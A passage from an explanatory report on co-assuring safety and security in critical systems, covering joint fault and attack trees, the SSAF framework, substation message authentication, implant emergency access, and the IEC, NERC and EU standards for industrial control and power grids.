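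STPA-Sec produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether the credential matters more than the controller fault. Kolb and colleagues describe the analysis as a manual process that needs expert knowledge of the field. They found that it can uncover conflicts between safety and security but has no notation for recording how the two affect each other. Johnson and Kelly report on an automotive trial in which STPA-Sec was most useful while the product was still a concept, but did not by itself meet all the needs of a joint assessment.

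### Four relations between safety and security measures

An analysis of faults and attacks should also show how measures against one affect the other. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compared methods that consider both, and Kolb and colleagues credit it with the four relations between safety and security that later authors use.

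The first is conditional dependency, in which a safety requirement depends on a security requirement, or the reverse. For example, the pump's limiter protects the patient only if outsiders cannot change its ceiling. In the reverse case, a login check might work only while the hardware that performs it is free of faults.

In mutual reinforcement, a measure serves both safety and security. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems*, give the example of fire protection in a data centre, which protects both the building and the data. The mechanical ceiling on the pump is similar, since it limits the dose whether an excessive command comes from a fault or an intruder. Kolb and colleagues point out that one measure can also reinforce another without being reinforced in return.

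Antagonism means that safety and security measures conflict. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors after rolling over, which helps rescuers but could also help thieves. A password on the pump could delay a nurse in an emergency. Designers have to settle such conflicts case by case.

Finally, the measures may be independent. A drip-proof casing does nothing for the confidentiality of patient records, and encrypting the records does nothing to keep out water. This is a statement about measures, and it differs from the statistical independence that the pump calculation assumed. Two events A and B are statistically independent if

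$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

Events can satisfy this equation even when the measures against them are closely connected. The controller fault and the limiter fault, for instance, may be statistically independent, but making either one rarer reduces the harm that the other can do. Kolb and colleagues therefore call two events independent only if they are statistically independent and neither reinforces the other.

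### What the joint models lack

Kolb and colleagues searched the literature up to 2020 and compared fourteen formalisms, meaning modelling notations with defined rules. In each, they tried to model a door that should be unlocked during a fire but locked against burglars. Seven combine fault trees with attack trees. Others come from software verification, probability theory or general systems engineering.

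Their main finding was that researchers still did not understand well how safety and security interact. All fourteen combined an existing safety notation and an existing security notation in one diagram, and none introduced a new construct for expressing an interaction. Only five could represent all four relations. In the simplest combined trees, for example, attacks can cause faults but faults cannot make attacks possible, so these trees cannot represent the attacker who waits for a limiter to fail.

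The measurements were not new either. Analysts could still calculate the mean time to failure or an attacker's probability of success, but not how much a given security measure increases or reduces safety. The examples were also small. The largest tree in the comparison had 24 gates, whereas researchers have published many large case studies of safety or security alone. It is therefore unclear whether a merged model of an entire power station or hospital would remain readable, or whether a computer could solve it.

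Chockalingam and colleagues also found that all seven methods they reviewed helped analysts identify risks, and five helped them estimate the size of those risks. Only one covered risk evaluation, the stage at which someone compares the result with a criterion and decides what to do. This stage matters most to a certifier, who cannot tell whether the pump is acceptable from just a probability for faults and a rating for attacks.

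Researchers have since filled some of these gaps. Kolb and colleagues noted that Pareto analysis was missing, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg supplied it and tested it on a model of an oil pipeline. However, that work analyses the attacker's trade-off between cost and success, so it does not directly settle a designer's choice between a quick login and a strong one. Other researchers have added countermeasures to the trees. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies the extended model to smart grid and aerospace cases, and *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies it to satellites. The satellite paper still cites the finding that no model precisely represents the interactions between safety and security.

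### Separate analyses that meet at set points

In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly conclude that merging safety and security analyses is the wrong aim. They observe that several major security patches can come out in the time a joint analysis takes, and that existing methods give no clear way to add new threat information without re-evaluating the whole system. They also note that safety teams are often large and well established while security teams are small, so there may not be enough security engineers available for a method that requires everyone in the same room for days.

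Their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) is a procedure for linked analyses. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis, sets out five steps:

1. The two teams agree on shared goals, a dictionary of terms and the synchronisation points at which they will exchange information. The dictionary can contain separate definitions of "likelihood" for safety and security, as long as both teams understand how they relate.
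2. Each team, working alone, plans its own analyses, lists the information they require and records any gaps.
3. Each team builds an argument for its own property and ties every claim to the evidence behind it.
4. The teams meet and link particular items across the boundary, such as a vulnerability on one side and a hazard on the other.
5. When something changes, the teams follow the links to find which claims it affects.

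Engineers start with the ordinary work of safety and security teams. From this they produce a safety argument and a security argument, an explicit map of the connections between them, and a further argument that the teams are managing the risks at those connections. Johnson calls these interaction risks. For example, a firewall may block a "stop" command, so that a measure taken for security raises the likelihood of an accident.

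Johnson demonstrates the steps on an insulin pump, using published analyses by different authors to imitate teams that work separately. The safety argument includes a claim that the designers have adequately reduced the risk that the pump receives a command to deliver too much insulin. A fault tree supports this claim, and one of its basic events is someone maliciously issuing commands. The security analysis includes a tree of attacks and defences with a node for the same event, and Johnson links this node to the fault tree.

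In October 2016, researchers disclosed weaknesses in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. Its communications were unencrypted and its pairing with the remote control was weak, so an outsider could impersonate the remote and trigger a dose. Johnson adds these weaknesses to the attack tree, where they bypass the defences and make the malicious command possible. Because the trees are linked, the corresponding event in the fault tree becomes possible too, and the evidence no longer supports the safety claim. The safety engineers learn which claim has failed without studying radio protocols. They still have to decide how to respond, possibly with a recall.

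The links can also connect standards. In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) sorted 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 security requirements from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, into seven types. They linked requirements of the same type. For example, a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time is linked to a security requirement about how the system allocates its resources. They used these links to build a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating how the probability of one event depends on others. If a practitioner reports a violated security requirement, the network gives the probability that safety requirements about timing, failure behaviour or communication no longer hold.

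This was an exercise on paper, and its results depend on the quality of the links. Johnson and colleagues chose the groupings by expert judgement, but they used a documented procedure so that others could challenge the groupings. The network does not represent time. They add that a complex system might need many more states than the four in their simplified model, which could make the model too complicated to be useful.

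The second part of the framework concerns people. A technically correct link is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it, or if the safety team receives a warning after it has finalised the design. The teams therefore also make claims about competence, deadlines, responsibilities and tools, and examine them as they would technical claims. Johnson and colleagues expect that companies will need a new role, similar to a systems integrator, to look after the links.

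SSAF misses any connection between a security threat and a safety hazard that nobody identifies. Johnson gives the example of a future insulin pump that uses machine learning to manage doses. A competitor trying to copy the model might send the pump large numbers of replayed messages and unintentionally trigger excessive doses. A security team could treat this as an intellectual property issue and never mention it to the safety team. Johnson says that such indirect effects are very difficult to analyse and that the analysis depends on expert judgement. Johnson also describes the evaluation of the framework as partial.

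Practitioners have begun to use SSAF. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British-based professional body, uses it to structure a joint assurance case in its guidance *Security Informed Safety* (2025). According to the club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the group is still writing guidance on how to evaluate risk where safety and security meet, the stage that Chockalingam and colleagues found most neglected. A UK government publication on defence projects, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors* (2025), also favours aligning the analyses from the start, and recommends that teams trace requirements consistently and escalate those outside their remit. However, the accompanying guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses*, reports that growing interest in co-assurance has not yet produced useful tools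 and practice in UK defence.

### Merged or linked?

The infusion pump is the best argument for a merged analysis. Its controller and limiter look like independent safeguards until someone draws them in one diagram with the credential. If the credential appears only once in a merged tree, software automatically identifies it as a single point of failure. Two linked teams would find the problem only if the safety team had told the security team that the pump's safety case depends on the controller and the limiter failing independently. Safety engineers make that assumption when they multiply the two failure probabilities, and they may not realise that anyone else needs to know about it.

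However, a merged analysis encourages people to put unlike quantities on one scale. Johnson and colleagues regard safety and security risk as incommensurable, and suspect that this is one reason companies have not widely adopted merged methods. They also object that many of these methods are extended safety techniques that discard much of the security information. The FMVEA table supports their first point, since the same column can contain a score of 7 and a rate of 1 in 10,000, which are not comparable. That objection is weaker against methods that keep probability and cost separate, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's does.

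Maintenance is a more serious difficulty, because a team that had to rebuild a merged model for every new vulnerability would fall behind. With linked analyses, the security team can update its own part and alert the safety team only when a change affects a hazard. Johnson and Kelly also note that a transparent safety argument can show attackers a system's weaknesses, and a merged model would reveal more of them. Separate analyses let a company share the safety argument widely and restrict access to the details of possible attacks.

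The two approaches are closer in practice than the debate suggests. Johnson's link for the insulin pump joins a fault tree to an attack tree, as the merged methods do, but for a single hazard. SSAF lets the teams use whatever method suits each synchronisation point. Engineers therefore mainly need to decide how much of the system to cover in a merged analysis. The published examples are small, which is a reason to keep that part small.

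Engineers could sensibly run linked analyses for the whole system and build a merged model wherever the safety case multiplies probabilities together. At each of those places, they would have to check whether one person, password, network or software update could defeat all the safeguards at once. For the pump, this check takes a few minutes and doesn't require an attack rate. If one of these could defeat them all, separating the safeguards will usually be more useful than estimating how often someone will attack them.

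## What happens when safety and security call for opposite designs?

When a safety measure conflicts with a security measure, engineers can usually find a compromise that provides most of the safety and security needed, but somebody has to accept the risk that remains. The best-measured conflict comes from electricity substations.

### Three milliseconds to open a breaker

When a branch falls on a power line, a protective relay must get the circuit breaker open before the fault current damages equipment. Older substations carry that command on a dedicated wire. Newer ones send it as a message over an Ethernet network, following IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations. The standard allows 3 milliseconds for its most urgent messages. Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Validation Practices for Ethernet Networks*, divide the transfer time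 into three parts:

$$t = t_a + t_b + t_c$$

The sending device takes tₐ to prepare the message, the network takes t_b to carry it, and the receiving device takes t_c to process it. The network's share can be tiny. Chelluri and colleagues calculate that a 100-byte message can cross 20 network switches in 0.11 milliseconds if no other traffic delays it.

These event messages, called GOOSE messages, have no built-in security. According to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), any device on the local network can replay or fabricate them, so an intruder could open a healthy breaker. The receiver could require proof of who sent each message, but creating the proof lengthens tₐ and checking it lengthens t_c.

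A companion standard, IEC 62351, covers this proof. Its 2007 rules called for digital signatures, in which the sender signs each message with a private key and receivers check it with a public one. Fuloria, Anderson and colleagues (2010) objected in *The Protection of Substation Communications* that a 1.7 GHz Intel processor needed 7 to 8 milliseconds just to sign with the shortest key a prudent manufacturer would use. The 2020 revision switched to message authentication codes, which use one secret key shared by the sender and receivers (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication*). The sender uses the key to calculate a short tag from the message, and each receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ.

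Two sets of measurements support the switch. *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (Alshowkan, Evans and colleagues, 2021) timed both methods on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) timed the codes on a modest PC that imitated a relay.

| Method and test | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
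|---|---|---|
| RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key (Alshowkan and colleagues) | 25.3 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Authentication code (Alshowkan and colleagues) | 0.89 ms | 0.93 ms |
| Authentication code (Herath and colleagues) | Under 1 ms, from earlier work | 0.38 ms on average, 0.64 ms at most |

On the Raspberry Pi, a signature would take ten times the 3 milliseconds allowed. The code takes 1.8 milliseconds, which leaves 1.2 for everything else.

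Even the codes can be too slow for the current and voltage readings that measuring devices stream to the relays. At 4,000 readings a second, a receiver has 0.25 milliseconds for each, so it would fall steadily behind if every check took 0.38 milliseconds. The fastest standard rate, 96,000 a second, leaves about 0.01 milliseconds. Hussain and colleagues propose authenticating only the parts of the message that change, and using a lighter code with about 90% less delay than HMAC, one of the codes in the 2020 revision.

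The faster method is less secure. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out that any device with the shared key can forge messages from the others, whereas only the holder of a private key can sign. Herath and colleagues also replayed a recorded command in an attack on their test network, and it passed the check because its tag was genuine. Adding a check on the order of messages stopped the replay but raised the average processing time to 0.54 milliseconds. None of their methods could make up for messages blocked by an attacker, and a breaker that receives its command late may open too late to protect the equipment.

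In *Towards a security architecture for substations*, Fuloria and Anderson doubt that devices inside a substation should authenticate each other. They would secure the substation's boundary instead, because badly implemented cryptography makes a system fragile and a delay in an emergency could be hazardous. For instance, if a relay had an out-of-date key, the breaker would discard its genuine commands. Their argument relies partly on anyone on the internal network being physically inside the substation and able to tamper with the equipment by hand, which was not true of the intruders in Ukraine or Poland. However, the 2015 intruders in Ukraine sent their commands through the operators' systems, so devices that checked authentication codes would probably still have accepted them.

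### Opening a stranger's implant

If a woman with an implanted defibrillator collapses far from home, an emergency doctor may need to change the implant's settings within minutes, using a programmer, the external device that communicates with it by radio. The doctor has never met her, and she can't supply a password. Yet the implant should refuse an attacker with similar equipment. *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?* includes both demands in its nine security requirements for implants: authorised users must be able to access the device, and both ends of the connection must verify each other's identity before disclosing important information.

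The commercial implants and programmers that *Security Mechanism Based on Hospital Authentication Server* describes had no access control, which suits the emergency doctor and the attacker equally well. It reviews several proposed remedies. A hospital could restrict who uses its programmers, but an attacker may own one. The implant could require a password, but an attacker might intercept it on the way. Another proposal gives the programmer a master key, K_M, and gives each implant a key of its own, calculated from the master key and the implant's serial number d:

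$$K_d = f(K_M, d)$$

The programmer obtains the implant's serial number and uses the function f to calculate the implant's key and gain access. The results of f look random to anyone without the master key. If every hospital's programmer held the same master key, the doctor could treat a patient from anywhere.

But a thief who extracted the master key from one programmer could then open every implant that relied on it, and wider access makes such a theft more likely. Suppose 5,000 emergency departments each have a programmer, and each programmer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key in a given year. Both figures are invented. The chance of at least one leak is then

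$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

or 39% a year.

For patient records, hospitals use a different compromise called break-the-glass access. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* explains, a clinician can override the normal controls in an emergency but must give a reason, and the system logs the access for later review. *Emergency Medical Access Control System Based on Public Blockchain* proposes a pendant that an emergency doctor can activate for a patient who cannot act.

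These ideas are harder to apply to implants. The prospect of a review may deter an employee from reading a neighbour's records, but a review after an attacker reprograms a pacemaker comes too late to protect the patient. A patient may also have left a pendant at home. Designers could make an implant's emergency override work only at touching distance, which would stop an attacker across the street but not one standing beside the patient on a train.

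### Locked out during an alarm

Many computers block an account after several failed logins, to stop people from guessing passwords. In a control room, the same rule could shut out a flustered operator who mistypes a password during an alarm. An attacker could also enter wrong passwords on purpose, then cause trouble while the operators are locked out.

ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), part of the 62443 family, requires that products with a login be able to limit failed attempts. But its guidance advises against automatic lockouts on operator workstations where an emergency calls for an immediate response. NIST, the US standards institute, gives similar advice in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. It applies the limit to accounts and computers that the plant doesn't need for continuous operation, such as administrator accounts and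 engineering workstations. For others, it suggests that plants log the failures and alert security staff. Since many operators stay logged in constantly, NIST also suggests putting their displays in areas with controlled physical access.

Making users wait longer after each failed login is a milder alternative to locking them out. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a scheme in which 20 guesses take 34 minutes, while someone who mistypes once or twice hardly notices. But if the delay applies to the account rather than to the attacker's connection, an attacker who keeps guessing can keep the real operator waiting.

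Without a lockout, anyone who can reach the operator's workstation can keep guessing passwords. A locked door is an adequate substitute only if nobody can reach the workstation over a network, the way intruders did in Ukraine in 2015.

### Patches for approved software

Security patches are urgent because attackers can exploit a flaw until it is patched, and publishing the patch can show them where the flaw is. But changing safety software quickly is risky. Its approval depends on evidence about a particular version, and a bad change would introduce a systematic failure into every copy. Engineers therefore revalidate the changed software by repeating enough tests and analysis to show that the safety function still works.

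Whether to wait for revalidation depends on how the danger from attackers compares with the danger from a faulty patch. Let h be the expected number of accidents per year that attackers would cause through the unpatched flaw, and T the time that revalidation takes, in years. Let q₀ be the chance that the patch itself causes an accident if engineers install it untested, and q₁ the chance after revalidation. If the accidents are equally severe, waiting is safer when

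$$q_0 - q_1 > hT$$

Suppose three months of revalidation would reduce the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Waiting is safer only if attackers would cause an accident less often than about once every 280 years. Engineers may be able to estimate q₀ and q₁ from earlier changes, but h can rise suddenly if someone publishes an attack method.

Abbott's 2017 pacemaker recall raised this problem on a large scale. According to *Adoption of Blockchain in Health Care*, the recall covered 745,000 devices, including 280,000 outside the United States. The update was meant to fix a weakness that had no known victims. At a hypothetical failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have disabled about seven patients' pacemakers.

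Whatever the regulator's rules on patching, engineers can avoid much of the problem by separating software that needs frequent patches from the software that performs the safety function, as Braband proposes for railways. If the flaw is in the safety software itself, the owner can block the attacker's route with a firewall until revalidation is finished. ISA accepts such external measures when a component cannot meet a security requirement on its own. The owner may still overlook a route, as happened at the smaller Polish heat plant, which the attackers reached from a wind farm.

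### Safe states and locked states

Several of these conflicts come from different ideas about what a machine should do when something goes wrong. Safety engineers want it to fail to a safe state, in which the hazard can't cause harm. Security engineers often want it to fail to a locked state, in which it refuses commands until someone proves their identity. A chemical plant's shut-off valve can do both by closing and then ignoring requests to reopen, but a door that must open in a fire and keep out burglars can't. A breaker fails to a locked state when it discards a command with the wrong tag, but if the command was genuine, the fault current keeps flowing.

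A safe state can also help an attacker who only wants to stop the plant. If they know what triggers a shutdown, they may be able to cause one at will.

Some equipment has no safe off state. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient, and locking out the nurse who needs to adjust it could be nearly as dangerous. NIST recognises that cutting the power to some industrial equipment may be impossible or inadvisable. One alternative it suggests is having the equipment fail to a known state.

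For a ventilator, that could mean ignoring the network, sounding an alarm and continuing at the last settings a clinician confirmed, while still obeying the controls on its front panel. Staff would also need a hand-operated breathing bag nearby in case the machine stopped. Some risk would remain, because a patient's needs change and the confirmed settings may soon be wrong. Anyone at the front panel could also change the settings, but requiring a login there would bring back the lockout problem.

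### Early and late settlement

The usual lesson is that conflicts between safety and security are easier to settle during design than after separate approvals. This is plausible because moving the frequently patched software to its own computer during design means changing some drawings. After approval, the same move may require new hardware, repeated tests and another application to each approving body, and a change that satisfies one body may undermine the other's approval. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report also known as IEC TR 63069, recommends ways to coordinate safety and security over a system's life cycle and covers trade-off analysis.

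The evidence on cost is thin. The best example is the 2007 signature rule. Fuloria and colleagues thought its drafters had started from a preferred technology and not analysed the threats specific to substations. To comply, manufacturers would have needed faster cryptographic hardware. The survey found only one chip advertised as signing and verifying within 4 milliseconds, and buying it would have meant export controls and reliance on a single supplier. Fuloria and colleagues argued that authentication codes would perform well enough at a fraction of the cost, but they did not estimate the total cost of either option. The revision came 13 years after the original rule, but it corrected a standard rather than a product that had already passed two approvals.

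The pacemaker recall shows how many devices a late fix can involve, but its cause was inadequate protection, not a conflict between safety and security approvals. Settling such a conflict early is probably cheaper in most cases than settling it late, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two costs, so the size of the saving is unknown.

A design compromise between safety and security may not last, either. Substation equipment stays in service for a long time, and Hussain and colleagues warn that quantum computers could break the methods substations now use to distribute shared keys. Alshowkan and colleagues note that a device's computing power is typically fixed once it is deployed, so stronger cryptography may require new equipment. Designers can prepare by leaving spare processing time and memory, and by keeping the parts most likely to change out of the safety function.

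## What do the standards for power grids and industrial control require?

The main industrial safety standards require engineers to consider attackers when they list a plant's hazards, but refer them to a separate series of standards for most other security work. In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a manufacturer can skip a "should" clause and still claim to meet the standard. IEC publishes its standards as recommendations for international use, so a company must comply with them only if a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

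### Attackers in the safety standards

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces both standards' security clauses. Under IEC 61508, the general standard, engineers "shall" determine hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". The wording for the next steps is weaker. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, engineers "should" carry out a security threats analysis, and if they identify threats, they "should" analyse vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. The manual for a piece of safety software "shall" describe any security measures the software has, but the clause doesn't require the software to have any.

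On a literal reading, the maker of the shutdown system in the valve example could list "intruder disables the shutdown logic" as a hazard and do no further security analysis. An assessor could object that engineers must reduce this risk to a tolerable level, like any other. But the security clauses give no method for estimating how likely the attack is.

IEC 61511, the standard for process plants such as refineries, is stricter. Its 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still sells with a 2017 amendment, states that a security risk assessment "shall" be carried out on the safety system. The assessment must describe the devices it covers, the threats, their possible consequences and likelihood, and the measures taken. The designers must then make the system resilient against the risks identified. One of the more specific clauses allows staff to enable changes to the safety program only through a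 controlled process with measures such as authentication. This rule is directly relevant to the attack on the Saudi refinery, where the attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in programming mode.

The security assessment in IEC 61511 also covers unintended events that result from human error. It therefore covers a technician who overwrites the shutdown program by mistake as well as an intruder who does it on purpose. In this way, a safety standard combines a little safety and security analysis, though the assessment leaves out hardware faults such as worn parts.

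The chapter argues that neither standard would eliminate any of the weaknesses that Chatham House, a British think tank, reported at nuclear plants in 2015. Staff at some plants charged their phones from control room computers, and critical facilities sometimes kept factory passwords. The argument seems too harsh on IEC 61511 about passwords, because a factory password on a maintenance interface is hard to reconcile with the standard's clauses on access. A stronger complaint is that the standard gives no guidance on who should have access, so a plant could comply while giving access to its private security guards. However, the chapter relies on the wording of the clauses and does not compare plants that follow them with plants that don't.

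The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists the document as still in development. The new edition clarifies the standard's scope on security, human factors and artificial intelligence, but limits its security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. For other security matters, it refers readers to IEC 62443, the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security, and IEC TR 63069.

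A 2025 IEC draft went a little further. It said that if an assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk, it was "essential" to take measures in all relevant phases of the system's life. The British standards body BSI also put this sentence out for comment. In a standard, "essential" is weaker than "shall". The 2026 summary of the scope does not include the sentence, but that may be because the summary is shorter than the final text.

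None of these standards is law in itself. The European Union harmonises some standards, and a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard can presume that the product meets the corresponding legal requirements. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) notes that IEC 61508 isn't harmonised under any EU product directive, although companies follow it worldwide. The consultancy Gofore still described it as unharmonised in *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). IEC 61508 is influential mainly because customers demand it and other standards build on it.

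### Zones, conduits and target levels

IEC 62443 divides security work among the plant's owner, the suppliers of its products and the companies that install and maintain them. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* calls this a shared responsibility, but the owner performs the initial risk assessment and specifies the target security level.

Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), gives the method for doing so. The owner defines the system's boundary and access points, then estimates the worst result of a compromise. That estimate includes safety consequences, so for a hazardous process the security team consults the existing hazard analysis and functional safety assessments, which would show that the vessel can burst. The standard's definition of a consequence covers injuries, environmental damage, lost property,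 lost information and interrupted business.

The owner then groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and identifies the communication channels between them, called conduits. In the valve example, the office computers, the ordinary controller and the shutdown system could be three zones. If the controller displays the shutdown system's status, the link between them is a conduit, and the owner has to decide what may pass through it.

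Part 3-2 calls for safety-related equipment to have its own zone. If the owner can't separate it, the whole zone counts as safety-related, so the ordinary controller needs the same protection as the shutdown system. This requirement supports the independence that the SIL calculations assume, but doesn't guarantee it, because an intruder may get through the conduit.

If the initial risk is higher than the owner will tolerate, the team examines each zone and conduit in detail:

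1. It lists the threats and vulnerabilities.
2. It estimates the consequences and likelihood of an attack, without counting any countermeasures, and sets a target SL.
3. It evaluates the existing countermeasures and estimates the risk that remains.
4. If the remaining risk is too high, the owner adds countermeasures, transfers the risk or accepts it.

Managers with the authority to accept the risk must approve the results. IEC notes that every organisation has a different tolerance for risk. A regulator may have set the limit for accidental bursts at the same plant, so the safety and security assessments could differ on whether the same burst is tolerable.

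The target is often a list of seven grades. IEC explains that a zone or conduit can have a separate grade for each of seven requirements: identifying users, controlling what they do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. One of its examples is

$$SL = (3,3,3,1,2,1,3)$$

An owner might choose these grades for the shutdown system, including the 1 for confidentiality, because tampering with the system could kill someone, whereas reading its data seems harmless. But reading data could also lead to harm. In the infusion pump example, an intruder who could read the limiters' self-test results could look for a pump whose limiter had already failed. A security team would probably not raise the confidentiality grade unless the safety team had told them what the data revealed.

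Other parts of the series turn the targets into requirements for suppliers. Part 3-3 covers complete control systems, part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop products, and part 4-2 covers components such as controllers and software. Compensating countermeasures can bring old equipment up to the required level, so an owner doesn't have to replace every controller that lacks a login.

The series also limits the harm that security measures can do. According to ISASecure, it defines essential functions as those that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment. These include the safety function, ordinary control, and the operator's ability to see and adjust the equipment. In a system that requires high availability, security measures must not adversely affect these functions unless a risk assessment supports an exception. *Industrial Communication Networks*, the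 Indian standards bureau's synopsis of part 3-3, extends this rule to emergency procedures and warns that security measures from office computing often have the potential to disrupt them. The advice against locking operators out during an alarm follows the same rule. A European draft amendment, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify the clause on essential functions for components.

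### Using both series on one plant

A company that follows both IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 carries out two sets of activities and sometimes has to work with two definitions of the same word. IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on using the two series together. It is a technical report, so a company can claim to follow both series without following its advice. According to its introduction, the report arose from the question of whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate".

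The guide's approach is cooperation between a safety domain and a security domain. The safety domain consists of the people who work to IEC 61508 and their results, and the security domain is the equivalent for IEC 62443. Each domain has its own risk assessment, and both contribute to a higher-level one. The guide also covers how to prepare for and handle security incidents, and compares terms that the two series define differently. IEC gives 2026 as the guide's stability date, when the committee is due to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it.

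Its most consequential term is probably "security environment", an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are "in place and effective". Safety engineers who can assume such an environment don't have to model every attack themselves. The OPC Foundation, which maintains standards for communication between industrial machines, applies the idea in its specification for safety messages. It requires an appropriate security environment and a separate threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the finished application. Its compliance tests for the specification don't cover security, on the assumption that the underlying communication methods are secure enough.

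That division saves work, but it makes the safety figure conditional on security. Let pₛ be the shutdown function's probability of failure when the security environment is effective, and e the fraction of time during which an intruder has disabled the function. If dangerous pressure is equally likely at any time, the overall probability of failure is

$$p = (1-e)\,p_s + e$$

In the valve example, pₛ was 0.0005, in the SIL 3 band. If intruders had the function disabled 1% of the time, p would be about 0.0105, in the SIL 1 band. To stay within SIL 3, the fraction of time it was disabled, e, could be no more than about 0.0005, or four and a half hours a year. The Saudi attackers stayed in the refinery's network for two months after the first shutdown, though they did not have the safety function disabled throughout. An SL does not provide a value for e, so a system can meet both series of standards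 without anyone having checked that its safety figure still holds.

Machinery standards have a similar division. IEC 62061, which covers safety control systems on machines, leaves specific security measures to another document, according to IEC. That document is now a technical specification, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), which identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter when an attack could stop a machine from operating safely. The nuclear industry has a standard specifically about the link between safety and security, IEC 62859, which *Cyber LOPA* (2020) lists among its references. The standard's title refers to "requirements for coordinating safety and cybersecurity", and "requirements" is a stronger word than the "framework" in the title of IEC TR 63069.

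### Rules for the grid

The IEC reports that the energy sector has also adopted IEC 62443 and can combine it with IEC 62351, a series that covers authentication of substation messages. IEC 62443 helps a utility decide which zones need protection, and IEC 62351 provides technical means of protecting the messages entering or leaving them. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or purchasing contract requires them, but large grid operators in North America and Europe also face binding cybersecurity rules.

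In North America the rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Under a 2005 US law, NERC's reliability standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and penalties for a violation can exceed $1 million a day. Canadian provinces make the standards binding through their own arrangements. The CIP standards apply to the bulk electric system, broadly the large power stations and high-voltage lines, but not to most local distribution.

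Companies sort their computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to what their loss or misuse could do to the grid. The rules generally cover a system if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Stricter controls apply to the higher categories, in areas such as network boundaries, staff access, incident reporting and recovery. Companies must check for applicable security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each patch or adopt a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. This lets engineers lawfully delay a patch that could disturb a protective relay.

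NERC is concerned with the reliability of the electricity supply, not with injury as such. If a relay's failure could endanger a technician but not the wider grid, that danger would not make the relay high-impact. On reliability, though, the 2005 law treats accidents and attacks together. It defines reliable operation as avoiding instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures after a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", or an unanticipated equipment failure.

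NERC's planning standard, TPL-001, also treats accidental and deliberate causes together. Planners study how the grid would respond to the loss of lines, transformers and power stations. One of the extreme events is the loss of two generating stations, and the standard's list of possible causes for it includes severe weather, wildfires and a successful cyberattack. A planner can simulate this loss without estimating how often attackers succeed, because the grid responds the same way whatever the cause. The method works less well when an attacker chooses an unusual combination of targets. The 2015 attack in Ukraine affected more than 50 substations, which no ordinary fault would have disconnected together.

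The European Union's network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, Regulation 2024/1366, took effect in June 2024 and is directly binding in member states. Authorities identify companies whose compromise would have a high or critical impact on those flows, and these companies must assess their risks and apply minimum or advanced controls. Risk assessments recur at company, national, regional and Union levels. Several of the methods and controls had to be developed after the regulation took effect, so its practical requirements are being introduced in stages.

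A separate EU law, Regulation 2019/941 on preparing for electricity crises, requires national and regional plans to consider natural hazards, accidental hazards beyond the grid's normal safety margin, and the consequences of malicious attacks in one set of scenarios. As in North America, the rules connect accidents and attacks at the level of the whole grid. Neither the network code nor the CIP standards require a utility to combine faults and attacks in one model of a substation.

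Rules that sort companies or equipment by the impact each could have on its own can also miss attacks on many small sites. The 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms did not threaten the stability of the grid, but a similar attack on more farms might, even if each farm were too small to face strict controls.

### Separate certificates

The independent bodies that certify functional safety include the TÜV organisations, inspection companies with German origins. According to Gofore, they often assess components developed under IEC 61508 so that a plant builder can use the same component in different industries. A builder who wants assurance about security normally looks for a separate certificate.

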